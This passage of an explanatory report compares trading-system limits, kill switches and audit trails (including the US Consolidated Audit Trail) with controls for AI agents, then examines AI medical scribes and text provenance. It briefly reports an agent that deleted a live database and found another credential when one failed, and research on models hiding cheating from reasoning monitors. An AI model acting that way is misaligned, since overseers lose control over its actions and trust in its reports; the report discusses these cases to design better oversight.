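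The FCA used the firms' self-assessments, supporting documents and data, and meetings with them. These can show that a limit exists and is set at a sensible level, but they are weaker evidence of how a firm would cope on a holiday with one team on leave.

In February 2026, ESMA (2026), the EU's financial markets supervisor, issued a briefing to help national regulators supervise algorithmic trading consistently. It covers pre-trade controls, governance, testing and outsourcing. A section on AI sets out what to consider when assessing new risks and making sure that firms take "robust and responsible approaches" to advanced technology. The briefing is not binding, so RTS 6 remains the standard for a trading firm that uses AI.

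### Where the comparison with AI agents breaks down

Much of this would work in an office or a clinic. An organisation can put hard limits in software that its agents cannot change, count actions still in progress towards the total, and record which agent started which action. It can also decide in advance who may stop an agent and when, but choosing the limits is harder.

Every order has a price and a size in a common format, so software can reject a $444 billion order without knowing why anyone placed it. Most of an AI agent's actions have no comparable number for software to check. Two emails of the same length, for example, can do very different amounts of harm. The agent that deleted PocketOS's live database sent a single command, so a cap on the number of commands would not have stopped it.

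Some office work does involve numbers, such as payments, refunds and doses. Suppose the repeat-prescription agent handles 400 requests a day and normally changes 12 doses, and the practice sets it to stop after 30 changes. One day the agent misreads a phrase in hospital letters and would wrongly change 60 doses on top of the usual 12. If the right and wrong changes are evenly mixed, the limit stops it when about 25 patients have the wrong dose. That is better than 60, but the practice has to reach those 25 people before they take the tablets, whereas a broker can buy back shares. An error that affected only one patient a day would not trigger the limit.

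An agent may also look for a way around a limit. A conventional trading algorithm does nothing about a rejected order unless someone has programmed a response. When the PocketOS agent's credential did not work, it searched for another and found one. An organisation therefore has to put the limit at a point that every route passes through, as a broker does by checking orders on the last server before the exchange. This is difficult when an agent can use a browser, a command line and several other companies' services.

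People get around limits too, sometimes with good reason. In May 2018, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority, Citigroup was moving a client's 3.5 million shares from another bank by buying and selling the same number at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because each was over its size limit. Staff split the purchase into two smaller orders and entered one, for 2 million shares, before the closing auction ended. They did not see that the exchange had also rejected the sale until it was too late. The purchase pushed up the closing price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

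The exchange's limit had worked as designed on each order. The loss occurred because only part of one half of the transaction was completed, and the transaction was safe only as a whole. Much of what agents do is also safe only if all of it is completed, but there is no equivalent of an exchange that can pause everyone at once or cancel thousands of trades afterwards. An agent's work may run through an email provider, a bank and a hosting company, and each can stop only its own part.

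Stopping a trading system is comparatively simple, because an order that has not traded can usually be cancelled without leaving anything half done. Stopping the prescription agent could leave a patient without a prescription if it has cancelled her 5 mg tablets but not yet issued the 10 mg ones, and nobody may notice until she runs out.

The practice could have two controls. One would let the agent finish the cases it has started but take no new ones, which suits a slow or overloaded system. The other would freeze everything at once, for use when the agent is writing wrong doses. The freeze would also have to send a list of interrupted cases to a named person with the time and authority to complete or reverse each one by hand. The practice can check whether this works by freezing a test copy of the system halfway through a dose change and seeing which tablets, if any, the patient would receive.

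## Audit trails that let an outsider reconstruct what happened

After stopping an agent partway through its work, an organisation has to establish which cases the agent changed and on whose authority. The engineers who built the agent can often piece this together from their own files, but a regulator or an injured patient's family needs an audit trail, because they can't do the same and may not trust the engineers' files anyway.

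### Logs, traces and audit trails

Engineers keep a debugging log to find faults in their own software. It can be messy and incomplete, and they can delete it after a few weeks, because they don't need it to prove anything to anyone else. The emails that Knight Capital's staff left unread before the market opened were similar to a debugging log. They named the faulty function, but the name would have meant little to anyone who didn't know the code.

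A trace is for the user, who has to decide whether to accept a piece of work. The designer can shorten it or replace it with a summary, since a user who isn't satisfied can ask the agent to try again.

The reader of an audit trail wasn't there when the events happened and may distrust the organisation that kept the records. The trail therefore has to prove what happened even when the organisation would prefer that nobody knew. It must be complete, hard to alter and understandable without an engineer's help, and a saved trace can fail to meet all three requirements.

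### What to record about each event

An event is any step that changes something, passes work on or opens sensitive data. A usable record of it has eight fields:

- the time, from a clock that agrees with the clocks of the other systems
- the identity of the agent, which no other agent shares
- the version of the model and of its configuration (its instructions, tools and settings)
- the authority for the action, such as a standing rule or one person's approval
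- the data the agent read, as they stood at that moment
- the action the agent requested
- the effect, as observed in the system that was supposed to change
- the event that caused this one

The request and the effect need separate fields because they can differ. Deng and colleagues found that an action can go ahead even after a person clicks "Reject". In that case, a record of the decision alone would wrongly show that nothing had happened. The audit trail also needs a fixed copy of the data the agent used, because staff may correct a document afterward. An investigator who saw only the corrected version would not be able to tell why the agent made its mistake.

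### One prescription, three agents

Suppose the general practice in the invented repeat-prescription example now uses three agents. The first summarises hospital letters, the second proposes and issues prescriptions, and the third sends them to the dispensary. A pharmacist approves changes of dose. A patient who used to take 5 mg of a blood-pressure drug receives 10 mg tablets, faints, and complains. An outside investigator gets this trail:

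| Event | Time | Who, and which version | Authority | Data read | Action requested | Effect observed | Caused by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00:00 | Patient, through the app | Her own request | None | Ask for more tablets | Request opened | None |
| 2 | 09:00:04 | Letter agent, version 15 | Rule: summarise new letters | Hospital letter | Save "new dose: 10 mg" | Note saved | 1 |
| 3 | 09:00:07 | Prescribing agent, version 9 | Rule: propose changes the hospital asks for | Note from event 2; repeat list | Propose 10 mg | Proposal reached the pharmacist | 2 |
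| 4 | 11:42:30 | Pharmacist | Her authority to approve doses | Screen with the proposal and the note | Approve 10 mg | Approval saved | 3 |
| 5 | 11:42:31 | Prescribing agent, version 9 | Approval in event 4 | Approved proposal | Issue 10 mg tablets | Prescription exists for 10 mg | 4 |
| 6 | 11:42:35 | Dispatch agent, version 4 | Rule: send issued prescriptions | Prescription | Send to the dispensary | Dispensary confirmed 10 mg | 5 |

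The investigator starts at the bottom and follows the last column upwards, checking at each event whether the output matches the input. The dispatch agent sent the prescription it received. The prescribing agent issued the dose that the pharmacist had approved, and its proposal matched the note. The error entered at event 2, where the note does not match the letter. According to the letter, the practice was to raise the dose to 10 mg only if the patient's home readings stayed above 150, and they had not.

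The error could have stopped at event 4, but the pharmacist's screen showed the note and not the letter, so she could not see the missing condition. Without the "data read" column, the investigator would know only that a pharmacist had approved the wrong dose, and would probably blame her.

The causal links matter because the practice handles 400 requests a day. Nearly three hours passed between events 3 and 4, so a list sorted by time would put hundreds of events from other patients' cases between them. Timestamps can also put events in the wrong order. If the pharmacist's computer clock ran two seconds fast, the approval would be stamped 11:42:32, and the practice would seem to have issued the tablets before anyone approved them.

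The version number helps the practice find others affected by the same error. If version 15 of the letter agent went live the evening before, the practice can run the same letter through versions 14 and 15, several times each because a model's answers vary. If only version 15 drops the condition, the update is the likely cause. The practice can then list every note version 15 wrote and check those whose letters contain an "if".

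### Why the agent's reasoning is weak evidence

The table has no column for the letter agent's written reasoning. An organisation may want to keep that text but shouldn't treat it as an explanation of what the agent did.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer after the hint was added, the hint had almost certainly influenced it. In these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time.

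Those models are now old, and a quiz is very different from a prescription. A model can use a hint in a quiz without working anything out, whereas a long task may force it to write down intermediate steps that it needs. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found evidence for this more favourable view in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025). A second model caught cheating on programming tasks far better when it could read the first model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions. But when they trained a model to avoid reasoning that revealed cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. Mitchell and colleagues' 2026 warning about agents' traces is consistent with both results.

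So an admission in the reasoning text is a good lead, but the absence of one proves little. If the letter agent had written that it was ignoring the condition to keep the note short, an investigator should follow that up, but would learn nothing if it had written only that it had read the letter carefully. The same caution applies to explanations an agent gives afterwards, such as the PocketOS agent's account of why it deleted the database.

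Chen and colleagues detected the hint's influence by removing the hint and seeing the answer change. An investigator can test the prescription in much the same way, by running the letter agent on the original letter and on a copy with the conditional sentence reworded, then comparing the notes. This comparison is much better evidence than the agent's explanation, but it is possible only if the audit trail has kept the exact letter and the agent's version and settings.

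### Making alterations visible

An organisation that keeps its own trail could edit it after an accident. Hash chaining makes such edits visible. A hash function turns text of any length into a short fixed-length code, in such a way that changing one character gives a completely different code and nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same one. SHA-256, a widely used function, produces a code of 256 bits. In a chain, each event's code depends on the previous event's code:

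*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the full record of event *i*, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the code of the event before it, ‖ joins the two, and H is the hash function. The first event uses an agreed starting value in place of *h*ᵢ₋₁.

Suppose someone at the practice changes event 2 so that the note includes the condition, which would shift the blame to the pharmacist. An auditor who recalculates the codes gets a different *h*₂ from the stored one and knows that someone altered the trail there. To hide the change, that person must replace *h*₂ and every later code, because each code depends on the one before.

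A computer can recompute the codes in almost no time, so the chain protects the trail only if someone outside the practice holds a copy of a recent code. If the practice sends its latest code to its insurer every hour, changing any record older than the last delivery will produce a mismatch. Someone could still edit or delete records made since then without being detected. A mismatch also shows only that a record has changed, not what it used to contain, so the practice still needs a backup.

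Hash chaining does not protect against records that were false when the system wrote them, or against events the system never recorded. If an agent finds a stray credential and acts through a route that nobody logs, as the PocketOS agent might have done, the chain will be intact but the action will be missing from it.

Events missing from an audit trail can be found by comparing it with a second record kept by someone else. If the dispensary received 401 prescriptions and the practice's trail contains 400, one is missing from the trail. The comparison works only if both records identify each prescription by the same number. The US stock market uses this kind of comparison on a very large scale.

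### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is a database of orders for US shares and share options. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes the systems that preceded it. For decades, regulators sent brokers questionnaires known as "blue sheets", which became electronic in the late 1980s. Brokers have ten business days to reply, and the replies cover only completed trades, not orders that were changed or cancelled. Other databases covered parts of the market, but combining them was slow and error-prone.

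The SEC took months to reconstruct the Flash Crash, and in 2012 it ordered the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, to build a single audit trail. They reported that it was complete in July 2024.

The CAT follows each order using a method its designers call a "daisy chain". In a simplified example, a customer asks broker A to sell 10,000 shares. Broker A numbers the order A1 and passes it to broker B, which numbers it B7 and sends 6,000 shares to one exchange and 4,000 to another. Broker A reports that it sent A1 to broker B. Broker B reports that it received A1, renumbered it B7, and split it between the two exchanges. The exchanges report what they received and what happened to it. The central database matches the numbers and gives every event in the chain one common identifier.

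Each firm has to report only the number it received and the number it passed on, which is the equivalent of the "caused by" column in the prescription trail, so no firm has to know the order's whole route. Because both sender and receiver report, a missing report from one side leaves the other side's report without a match. Some trading firms want to end this double reporting for orders sent to exchanges, since the exchange reports the same order. That would save money, but it would also remove an independent check on the exchange's report.

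The process is slow compared with the trading it records. Firms must report by 8 a.m. on the day after a trade and correct errors by 8 a.m. on the third day. Regulators get corrected, linked records on the sixth. They can therefore use the CAT to reconstruct events and investigate people, but not to stop a crash while it is happening.

### Volume and cost

In 2016 the SEC expected the CAT to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The first budget for 2025 was more than $248 million, over four times as much, mainly because of trading activity. The plan's forecast was about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the CAT took in 109 trillion events in 2022 and 154 trillion in 2024, more than ten times the forecast.

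Its operators did become more efficient. According to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026), cloud computing fees were $136 million in 2022 and $135 million in 2024, although the number of events grew by 41%. The fees therefore fell from about $1.25 per million events to $0.88. At the lower rate, the general practice's 400 requests a day, with six events each, would cost about a fifth of a cent a day. A small organisation would pay far more per event, and hospital letters take up more space than share orders, but storage costs are unlikely to stop it from keeping a trail.

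For 2026 the exchanges approved a budget of about $156 million. SIFMA (2026), the trade association for US brokers, investment banks and asset managers, put it at about $147 million as of March. Part of the saving comes from storing less data, because the operators may now delete all data older than three years and some option quotes after six months. Better Markets (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for tighter financial regulation, points out that the SEC generally has five years to bring a securities fraud case. An organisation deciding how long to keep its agents' records should first consider how late a complaint could arrive.

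### The arguments for and against it

Better Markets' case for the CAT rests largely on frauds that the SEC used it to investigate. In one, an employee of an asset manager allegedly tipped off a friend before large trades, and the two made at least $47 million. In another, a man allegedly made more than $380,000 by moving the price with orders he meant to cancel. He allegedly sometimes spread these orders over several brokers or used other people's names. The SEC announced that its staff had used the CAT in both investigations.

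These announcements don't prove that the SEC would have missed the cases without the CAT. The second is more persuasive, because the blue sheets leave out cancelled orders, and a scheme spread over several brokers is hard to detect from any one broker's records.

Better Markets also argues that the CAT is cheap compared with fraud losses, which came to more than $750 million in the 202 securities and investment fraud cases sentenced in 2025 if the median loss is typical. This argument is weaker because total losses don't show how much fraud the CAT prevents, and some investment fraud never involves an order on an exchange. It also leaves out what brokers spend on reporting, which isn't in the CAT's budget.

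The industry's main complaint is about who pays for the CAT and who controls it. SIFMA says that brokers bear at least 80% of the cost but have no vote on the committee that runs the system, while the SEC uses the data most, effectively controls the system and pays nothing. A federal appeals court threw out the funding arrangement in July 2025. SIFMA obviously benefits if someone else pays, but it is right that a body that can demand more data without paying for it has little reason to demand less. The same problem can arise inside a company if the compliance department decides which records to keep and another department pays to keep them.

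SIFMA also warns that if regulators allow people to trade tokenised shares (digital tokens that represent shares) away from exchanges and brokers, those trades will not reach the CAT unless the SEC acts. The CAT would then hold a very detailed record of only part of the market, which could give a misleading picture of the whole.

### Removing the names

The original plan would have put customers' social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers in the same system as their trades. The American Securities Association, another industry group, called the CAT "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail ...*). The group objected to both warrantless surveillance and the risk of foreign hackers.

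In 2020, the SEC let the operators drop Social Security numbers, full birth dates and account numbers. In February 2025, it let them drop the names, addresses and birth years of US individuals. In January 2026, it ended the collection of names and addresses for everyone and allowed the operators to delete what they already held.

Regulators can still follow one customer across several brokers. The broker converts the customer's social security or taxpayer number into a second code and sends only that code. A separate part of the CAT then converts the code into a customer identifier. An investigator who sees suspicious trading under an identifier has to ask the broker who the customer is. The method is less reliable for foreign customers, who may have used different identity documents at different brokers and so have several identifiers.

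Better Markets replies that people have no constitutional expectation of privacy in the details they give a broker, and that hackers could steal the same data from the brokers. The legal claim may be right, though a class action is challenging the CAT. But hackers would have to breach many brokers separately to get the data that the CAT holds in a single database.

Removing the names also creates a security risk. Regulators now rely more on the blue sheet system to identify people, and one commenter told the SEC that a single reply could contain tens or hundreds of thousands of social security numbers in unencrypted text. If that is correct, removing names from a well-guarded database has increased the use of a less secure one.

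An agent's audit trail raises the same problem, because the prescription trail reveals a patient's illness. The practice could keep names in a separate table and use only a code in the trail. It could then delete a name without breaking the hash chain. But the trail will still contain sensitive details, so the practice has to record who reads it. In its review, the SEC asks how to stop someone at a regulator from using the CAT to watch a person out of "personal, competitive, or political animus".

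### The SEC's review

The SEC's chairman ordered that review in 2025, and the SEC asked for public comments on 16 April 2026. It even asked whether to "eliminate the CAT in favor of developing a different audit trail", according to the law firm Katten.

The SEC decided to keep the CAT. On 20 November it proposed to take over the system from the exchanges and FINRA and to pay for it with money from Congress. Exchanges and brokers would report substantially the same data, but directly to the SEC or a body it appoints. Traders Magazine's *SIFMA Statement on SEC Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) reports that SIFMA, which had asked for this, supports the proposal. Comments are open until 25 January 2027.

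The change would give the SEC a reason to care about cost. It would also make the trail depend on annual votes in Congress and put the data under the direct control of the agency that privacy campaigners worry about.

The proposal's rules on clock accuracy are relevant to any process that crosses several organisations. According to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), firms would have to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time standards, or within one second for clocks used only for manual orders and some other reports. They would have to check the clocks before the market opens and again during the day, and keep the results for at least three years. With clocks that accurate, the pharmacist's approval could not have seemed to come after the prescription.

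### Giving each agent an identity

The CAT can follow an order because every firm and customer in it has an identifier. Agents often have no identifier of their own, and one that uses an employee's login or token appears in the records as that employee. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a token Crane had created, so a log that recorded only the token would have shown the deletion as his.

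*Rethinking Health Care Regulatory Sandboxes Under the European Union AI Act* (Flores Ceballos, Cagigas Villar and López Tejerina, October 2026) proposes that the system log every time an AI agent opens a clinical record. Each entry would include a defined purpose, an identity that marks the agent as nonhuman, and a responsible person or organisation. The proposal is meant for regulatory sandboxes, supervised settings in which companies and hospitals test AI systems before release. Each EU country must have at least one sandbox by 2 August 2027.

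Their example is an agent that arranges follow-up care after a patient leaves hospital. It may need the appointment schedule, referral details and pending test results. The sandbox would check that the agent opens nothing else, and unjustified access would trigger the same kind of review a staff member would face.

This proposal has not been tested in a trial, and its value depends heavily on who fills in the purpose. If the agent writes its own, the field is just more reasoning text. The software that starts the task should set the purpose and name the patient as well as the type of work. With only "follow-up care" as its purpose, an agent could open the test results of every patient in the hospital without a mismatch. Naming the patient lets the software flag the first record that belongs to someone else.

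The responsible person's name can also go out of date, because people change jobs while agents keep running. A hospital can check whether the people named are really overseeing their agents by picking 20 entries at random, calling the person named in each, and asking whether they know about the agent and how to stop it.

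## Who wrote and who checked an AI-drafted medical record

An ambient scribe is software that records a doctor's conversation with a patient and drafts the medical note from it. In 2026, Epic and Oracle, two large makers of electronic health record (EHR) software, began to offer scribes that draft orders as well as notes. The doctor still signs, but may not have written any of the text.

### From the conversation to the signature

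Epic released its scribe, AI Charting, in February, according to HLTH's *Epic Releases Native AI Charting for Integrated Clinical Documentation* (2026). Epic says that it drafts the note and queues up orders based on what the doctor and patient say. Oracle (2026) announced on 2 February that its software could draft orders for tests, scans, prescriptions and follow-up appointments. With Oracle's product, a visit now goes roughly like this:

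1. The software records the doctor and patient talking and turns their speech into text.
2. A language model drafts the note. For hospital and emergency patients, Oracle says, it also uses notes from previous days.
3. The software drafts the orders the doctor mentioned. It fills in details using the patient's earlier orders, the doctor's favourites and the organisation's preferences.
4. The doctor reads the note and orders, changes what is wrong, and signs.

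In August, Oracle added suggested billing codes and summaries of the patient's record. Oracle (2026) says clinicians "remain responsible for reviewing, editing, and signing all documentation".

Because of the third step, an order can contain details that nobody mentioned in the room. If a doctor says "let's restart her blood-pressure tablets", the software might copy the dose from an order written before her kidneys got worse. Doctors using ordinary computerized order entry already had trouble telling a colleague's deliberate choice from a default. They may now have the same trouble with orders drafted in their own name.

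The note and the order also come from the same recording. When a doctor typed them separately, a pharmacist who saw 15 mg in one and 50 mg in the other would know something was wrong. If the software mishears "fifteen" as "fifty", both will probably contain 50 mg.

Epic has gone further with Ergo Visit, a tool that gathers information from the patient's record and guides the doctor through an appointment. An Epic executive says the aim was to redesign the office visit as if "starting from scratch" (Hughes, 2026, *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool*). Ochsner Health in Louisiana was the first health system to use it. MedTech Dive reports that Epic also wants AI Charting to become "an active assistant in the room".

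Doctors have good reasons to want this help. *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health* (Bruce, 2026) reports that users at one US health system finished their records up to 39% faster and cut after-hours record work by up to 16.6%. Both figures are maximums, so the typical saving was smaller, and neither measures whether the notes were right.

### What writing the note used to do

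Writing a note can be part of deciding what to do. In *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, Preston, Habli and colleagues (2026) call this external cognition, which means thinking partly by working with something outside your head, such as a page. A doctor who writes "chest pain, probably muscular" has to find reasons for "probably", and may realise that she never asked whether the pain comes on with exercise. She can still ask if she is writing during the visit, but if she first reads an AI draft that evening, the patient has already gone home.

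Doctors also used the note to record their thinking for colleagues. If a doctor wrote "probably", the next doctor knew the question was still open. Trainees practised putting their reasoning into words by writing notes, and a supervisor could read the notes and correct their reasoning.

Nobody has measured how much of this an ambient scribe removes, and Preston and colleagues rely on argument rather than an experiment. A doctor who isn't typing can also watch the patient more closely, which may improve the doctor's thinking. Before ambient scribes, doctors also signed much text they hadn't newly written, because EHRs let them copy old notes and import test results.

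### What a signature proves

In slides published by the National Academies, a clinician describes a patient who had serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system. They decided to stop the drug, but the AI scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus."

If the doctor had signed that note, her signature would have shown that she accepted the text and took responsibility for it, but not whether she had read the sentence. A doctor who has just decided to stop a drug is unlikely to type that the patient should continue it, so a signature was better evidence that the note matched the decision when doctors typed their own notes.

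*Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of 74 official documents on AI scribes, uses the term "drafting fiction" for the idea that machine-written text stays provisional until a clinician approves it. The analysis finds the idea useful because it lets hospitals adopt scribes while reassuring patients that a professional takes responsibility for the record. But the idea depends on checking, which official guidance often requires without defining it or providing time for it. The analysis recommends standards for checking, protected time to do it, and a way to report errors in AI-drafted notes.

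### What clinicians change, and why

Clinicians rewrite these drafts. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the drafts and final versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. The notes covered 33 specialties and were drafted by AI scribes from two companies. Software found 1,804 insertions, deletions and replacements, which the researchers grouped into 713 edits, each covering one or more neighbouring sentences.

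| What the edit changed | Share of edits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and procedures | 40.0% | Deleted "EEG not done" |
| Symptoms | 30.3% | "Cramping" became "cramping at night" |
| Medicines | 27.3% | "Keppra one pump" became "Keppra 500 mg" |
| Diagnoses | 25.9% | "Epilepsy" became "refractory focal epilepsy" |
| Certainty | 4.1% | "Due to" became "likely due to" |

One edit could fall into several categories, and the table omits some smaller ones. The first row covers the note's text about tests and procedures, not the orders queued for signature, so the study doesn't show how well clinicians check AI-drafted orders.

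It also doesn't show how often clinicians sign a draft unchanged, because the researchers selected only notes that contained edits. They had no recordings of the visits, so they couldn't tell whether an edit corrected the software's mistake, added something the clinician had never said aloud, or introduced a new error. The eight people who classified the edits agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

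Interviews with 30 clinicians at the same health system help explain the edits. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that 17 of them edited to protect accuracy. In one case, the software had recorded the transplant of a patient's spouse as the patient's own. In another, a nurse came in to discuss a different patient's chemotherapy, and the software included that discussion in the note.

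More of the clinicians gave other reasons for editing. Twenty-five added detail that their specialty needed, 25 edited to meet billing, legal or evidential standards, and 26 wanted a shorter or more professional note. A neurosurgeon made sure the history listed the weeks of physical therapy that an insurer requires before paying for an operation. Another clinician had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", as legal protection in case the patient turned out to have it.

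The number of edits is therefore a poor measure of a scribe's accuracy. A doctor may heavily edit a correct draft because it is too long, or leave a draft untouched because it is excellent or because they haven't read it. Most interviewees were frequent users, so the study provides little evidence about clinicians who tried the software and gave up.

Some clinicians had changed how they talk so that the software would record more. When a patient points at a rash, one clinician now says aloud where it is, for example on the right arm. This takes little effort and may prevent an error. But Guo and colleagues point out that a doctor who uses medical terms for the software to record may confuse the patient.

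### Checking from memory

Preston and colleagues call clinician oversight a "fragile safeguard". The doctor usually checks the draft after the visit and can compare it only with her memory of the conversation. By then she may have seen several similar patients. Reading the note can help her notice a wrong sentence, but if the software left out the patient's mention of black stools, nothing on the screen will remind her of it.

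Doctors also tend to check drafts quickly when the drafts are usually good. Hospitals buy AI scribes to save time, but if managers fill the saved minutes with another appointment, doctors have no time left to find the errors. Preston and colleagues doubt that more training or stricter accountability would solve this, because research in other industries has found that neither reliably corrects over-reliance on automation.

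Errors missed in review create work for people who weren't at the appointment. An AI scribe might turn "we could think about a scan" into "scan planned". A secretary then finds no order for a scan and has to work out whether the doctor forgot to place one or never decided to.

The argument is convincing but incomplete. Preston and colleagues don't give an error rate for signed notes, and the Irvine studies show that clinicians do make many substantive clinical changes. Review evidently catches some errors, but nobody knows what share.

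Preston and colleagues also question whether software should draft the whole note. It could instead help the doctor organise and recall information while she writes the important judgements herself. At Irvine, clinicians can already choose which sections to insert, and some use only those they trust. Guo and colleagues had earlier found that doctors edited most heavily in the assessment and plan, where they say what they think is wrong and what to do about it. A hospital could have doctors write that section themselves and leave the history to the scribe. Doing so would lose some of the time saved, but probably less than the section's length suggests, because doctors already rewrite much of it.

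Patients could also check the record, since they were in the room. *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era* describes how US federal rules have strengthened their access to visit notes. The tacrolimus patient might well have spotted the mistake. But a hospital can't rely on patients to catch errors, because some never open their notes and others won't understand the terminology.

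### Telling AI reports from human ones

A later reader may want to know whether a doctor or a machine wrote a note. Rouhizadeh, Sandralegar and colleagues (2026), in *The detectability paradox*, tested whether people could tell. They collected 4,212 medical reports in English and French, used a language model to extract the facts from each, and had other models write new reports from those facts. Nine raters, four qualified doctors and five still in training, then read 100 reports, half written by people and half by the model Phi-4. They identified the source correctly 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

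Rouhizadeh and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, on 1,474 reports in each language. When they tested it on 316 others, it was right 98% of the time. It seems to have relied on small differences in vocabulary that a human reader wouldn't notice.

The 98% figure is unlikely to hold for ordinary hospital notes. All the machine-written reports came from Phi-4, so the classifier learned one model's style. Each report was also entirely human-written or entirely machine-written, whereas an AI-drafted note usually contains both kinds of text by the time a doctor signs it. Human readers might find real notes easier to recognise as human-written, because most of the human-written reports were published case reports, which are more polished than hurried hospital notes.

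Even a classifier that is 98% accurate can produce many false accusations. Suppose a hospital bans AI drafting, and 20 of its next 1,000 reports break the ban. If the classifier is equally accurate on both kinds of report, it will correctly flag about 20 AI-drafted reports and wrongly flag about 20 of the 980 human-written ones, so about half of the accusations will be false.

Rouhizadeh and colleagues conclude that human oversight alone is no longer a reliable safeguard against AI errors. Their experiment doesn't test that, because the raters had to say who wrote a report, not whether it was correct. Someone who can't tell who wrote a report can still notice a tenfold overdose in it. The classifier doesn't help find errors either, since a correct AI report and a dangerous one may share the vocabulary that marks them as AI-written. The study does show that hospitals shouldn't expect readers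 to work out afterwards where a text came from. A hospital that uses a scribe doesn't need to guess, because its software can record the origin of each word as the note is written.

### Marking which words came from the model

In *Tracing the Pen*, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2026, Arash Nargesi and colleagues propose recording where text came from. According to a summary of their argument, *The charting front just got louder* (2026), they want a way to trace which words came from the model and which from the clinician. The options they discuss include a statement in the note or message that AI helped write it, and tags that the EHR company's software attaches to AI text. They also consider watermarks (hidden statistical patterns in the text) and detectors, but detectors can fail once someone edits or paraphrases the words.

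Tagging by word is technically possible. The National Academy of Medicine's *Characterizing the source of text in electronic health record progress notes* describes an earlier tool at the University of California, San Francisco, that separated typed, copied and imported text character by character. Researchers used it to analyse 23,630 notes.

Suppose an AI draft says "Joint pain due to lupus" and the doctor inserts "possibly" before "due". The model wrote five of the six words, but the doctor's word marks the diagnosis as uncertain. Labeling the whole note "drafted with AI" would hide her contribution. Tagging each word with its author would show it, and would be good evidence that she had read that sentence.

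The tags are much less informative about sentences she didn't edit. "Continue tacrolimus" would carry an AI tag whether or not she had checked it. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, says that an AI label alone is little evidence about accuracy. If nearly every note carries such a label, readers will probably stop noticing it.

Tags may also matter for later AI models. *Clinical Model Autophagy* warns that models trained on AI-written records could gradually lose rare cases, making records more uniform and diagnosis less reliable. The argument is theoretical, but developers can exclude AI-written text from their training data only if someone has tagged it.

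### Linking each sentence to its source

Sentence-level provenance helps a doctor to check a statement by linking it to the passage it came from. Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026), in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, built a version for summaries of a patient's old notes. It works as follows:

1. The software keeps track of which old note each sentence in the summary came from, and splits that note into sentences.
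2. A language model converts every sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. The software compares the summary sentence with each sentence in the note and selects the closest match.
4. If the similarity is at least 0.70, the software classes the sentence as "verified". Otherwise it classes it as "unverified".
5. When the doctor clicks on a summary sentence, the old note opens beside it, scrolled to the matching sentence, which is highlighted.

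The measure in steps 3 and 4 is cosine similarity. For two embeddings *a* and *b*, it is:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom treats each list as an arrow and multiplies the arrows' lengths together. Arrows pointing the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0.

Forty-six clinicians and medical students tried the tool on two invented patient records. They gave it an average of 86 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. When asked how likely they were to recommend it, 22 answered nine or ten out of ten and six answered six or less. Several liked being able to check a surprising statement without searching through a long note.

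Parambath and colleagues didn't measure how quickly people checked statements or whether they found more errors, and they say the study cannot show that the links help clinicians catch mistakes. The sessions also took place between November 2023 and January 2024, and used two tidy records that the team had written for the study.

The word "verified" is too strong. Similarity shows that two sentences are about the same thing, not that one supports the other. "Continue tacrolimus" and "Stop tacrolimus" share a drug and a subject, so they could easily score above 0.70. A doctor who clicked on the link would see the contradiction at once, but she might trust the label and not click. The links also can't lead her to a symptom that the software left out, because they start from what the summary includes.

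The source for a note drafted from a visit is the transcript. If the note wrongly says "Continue tacrolimus", a link from that line would take the doctor to the point where she told the patient to stop. This is far better than relying on her memory, but it works only while the transcript exists.

### What to keep

One visit can produce a recording, a transcript, summaries, draft notes and system logs. Foley & Lardner's *AI Transcription Tools in Health Care* (2026) warns hospitals' lawyers that each carries its own risks for privacy, access, retention and disclosure.

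IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold* (2025), a patient group's account of a *New England Journal of Medicine* article, says that most or perhaps all US institutions delete transcripts once the note is final. The evidence is informal, since hospitals don't publish their policies. Hospitals delete transcripts mainly because they fear malpractice suits. Deleting at that point leaves time to edit the note but destroys the transcript before a patient's lawyer would normally ask for it.

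The American Medical Association (AMA) has defended in court the practice of keeping ambient AI recordings out of the medical record. AMA's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* reports that it called recordings and transcripts "merely temporary administrative tools", like dictation and handwritten notes. It argued that only the doctor's final note reflects professional judgement and guides care. The court agreed that patients had no right to the recordings as part of their records.

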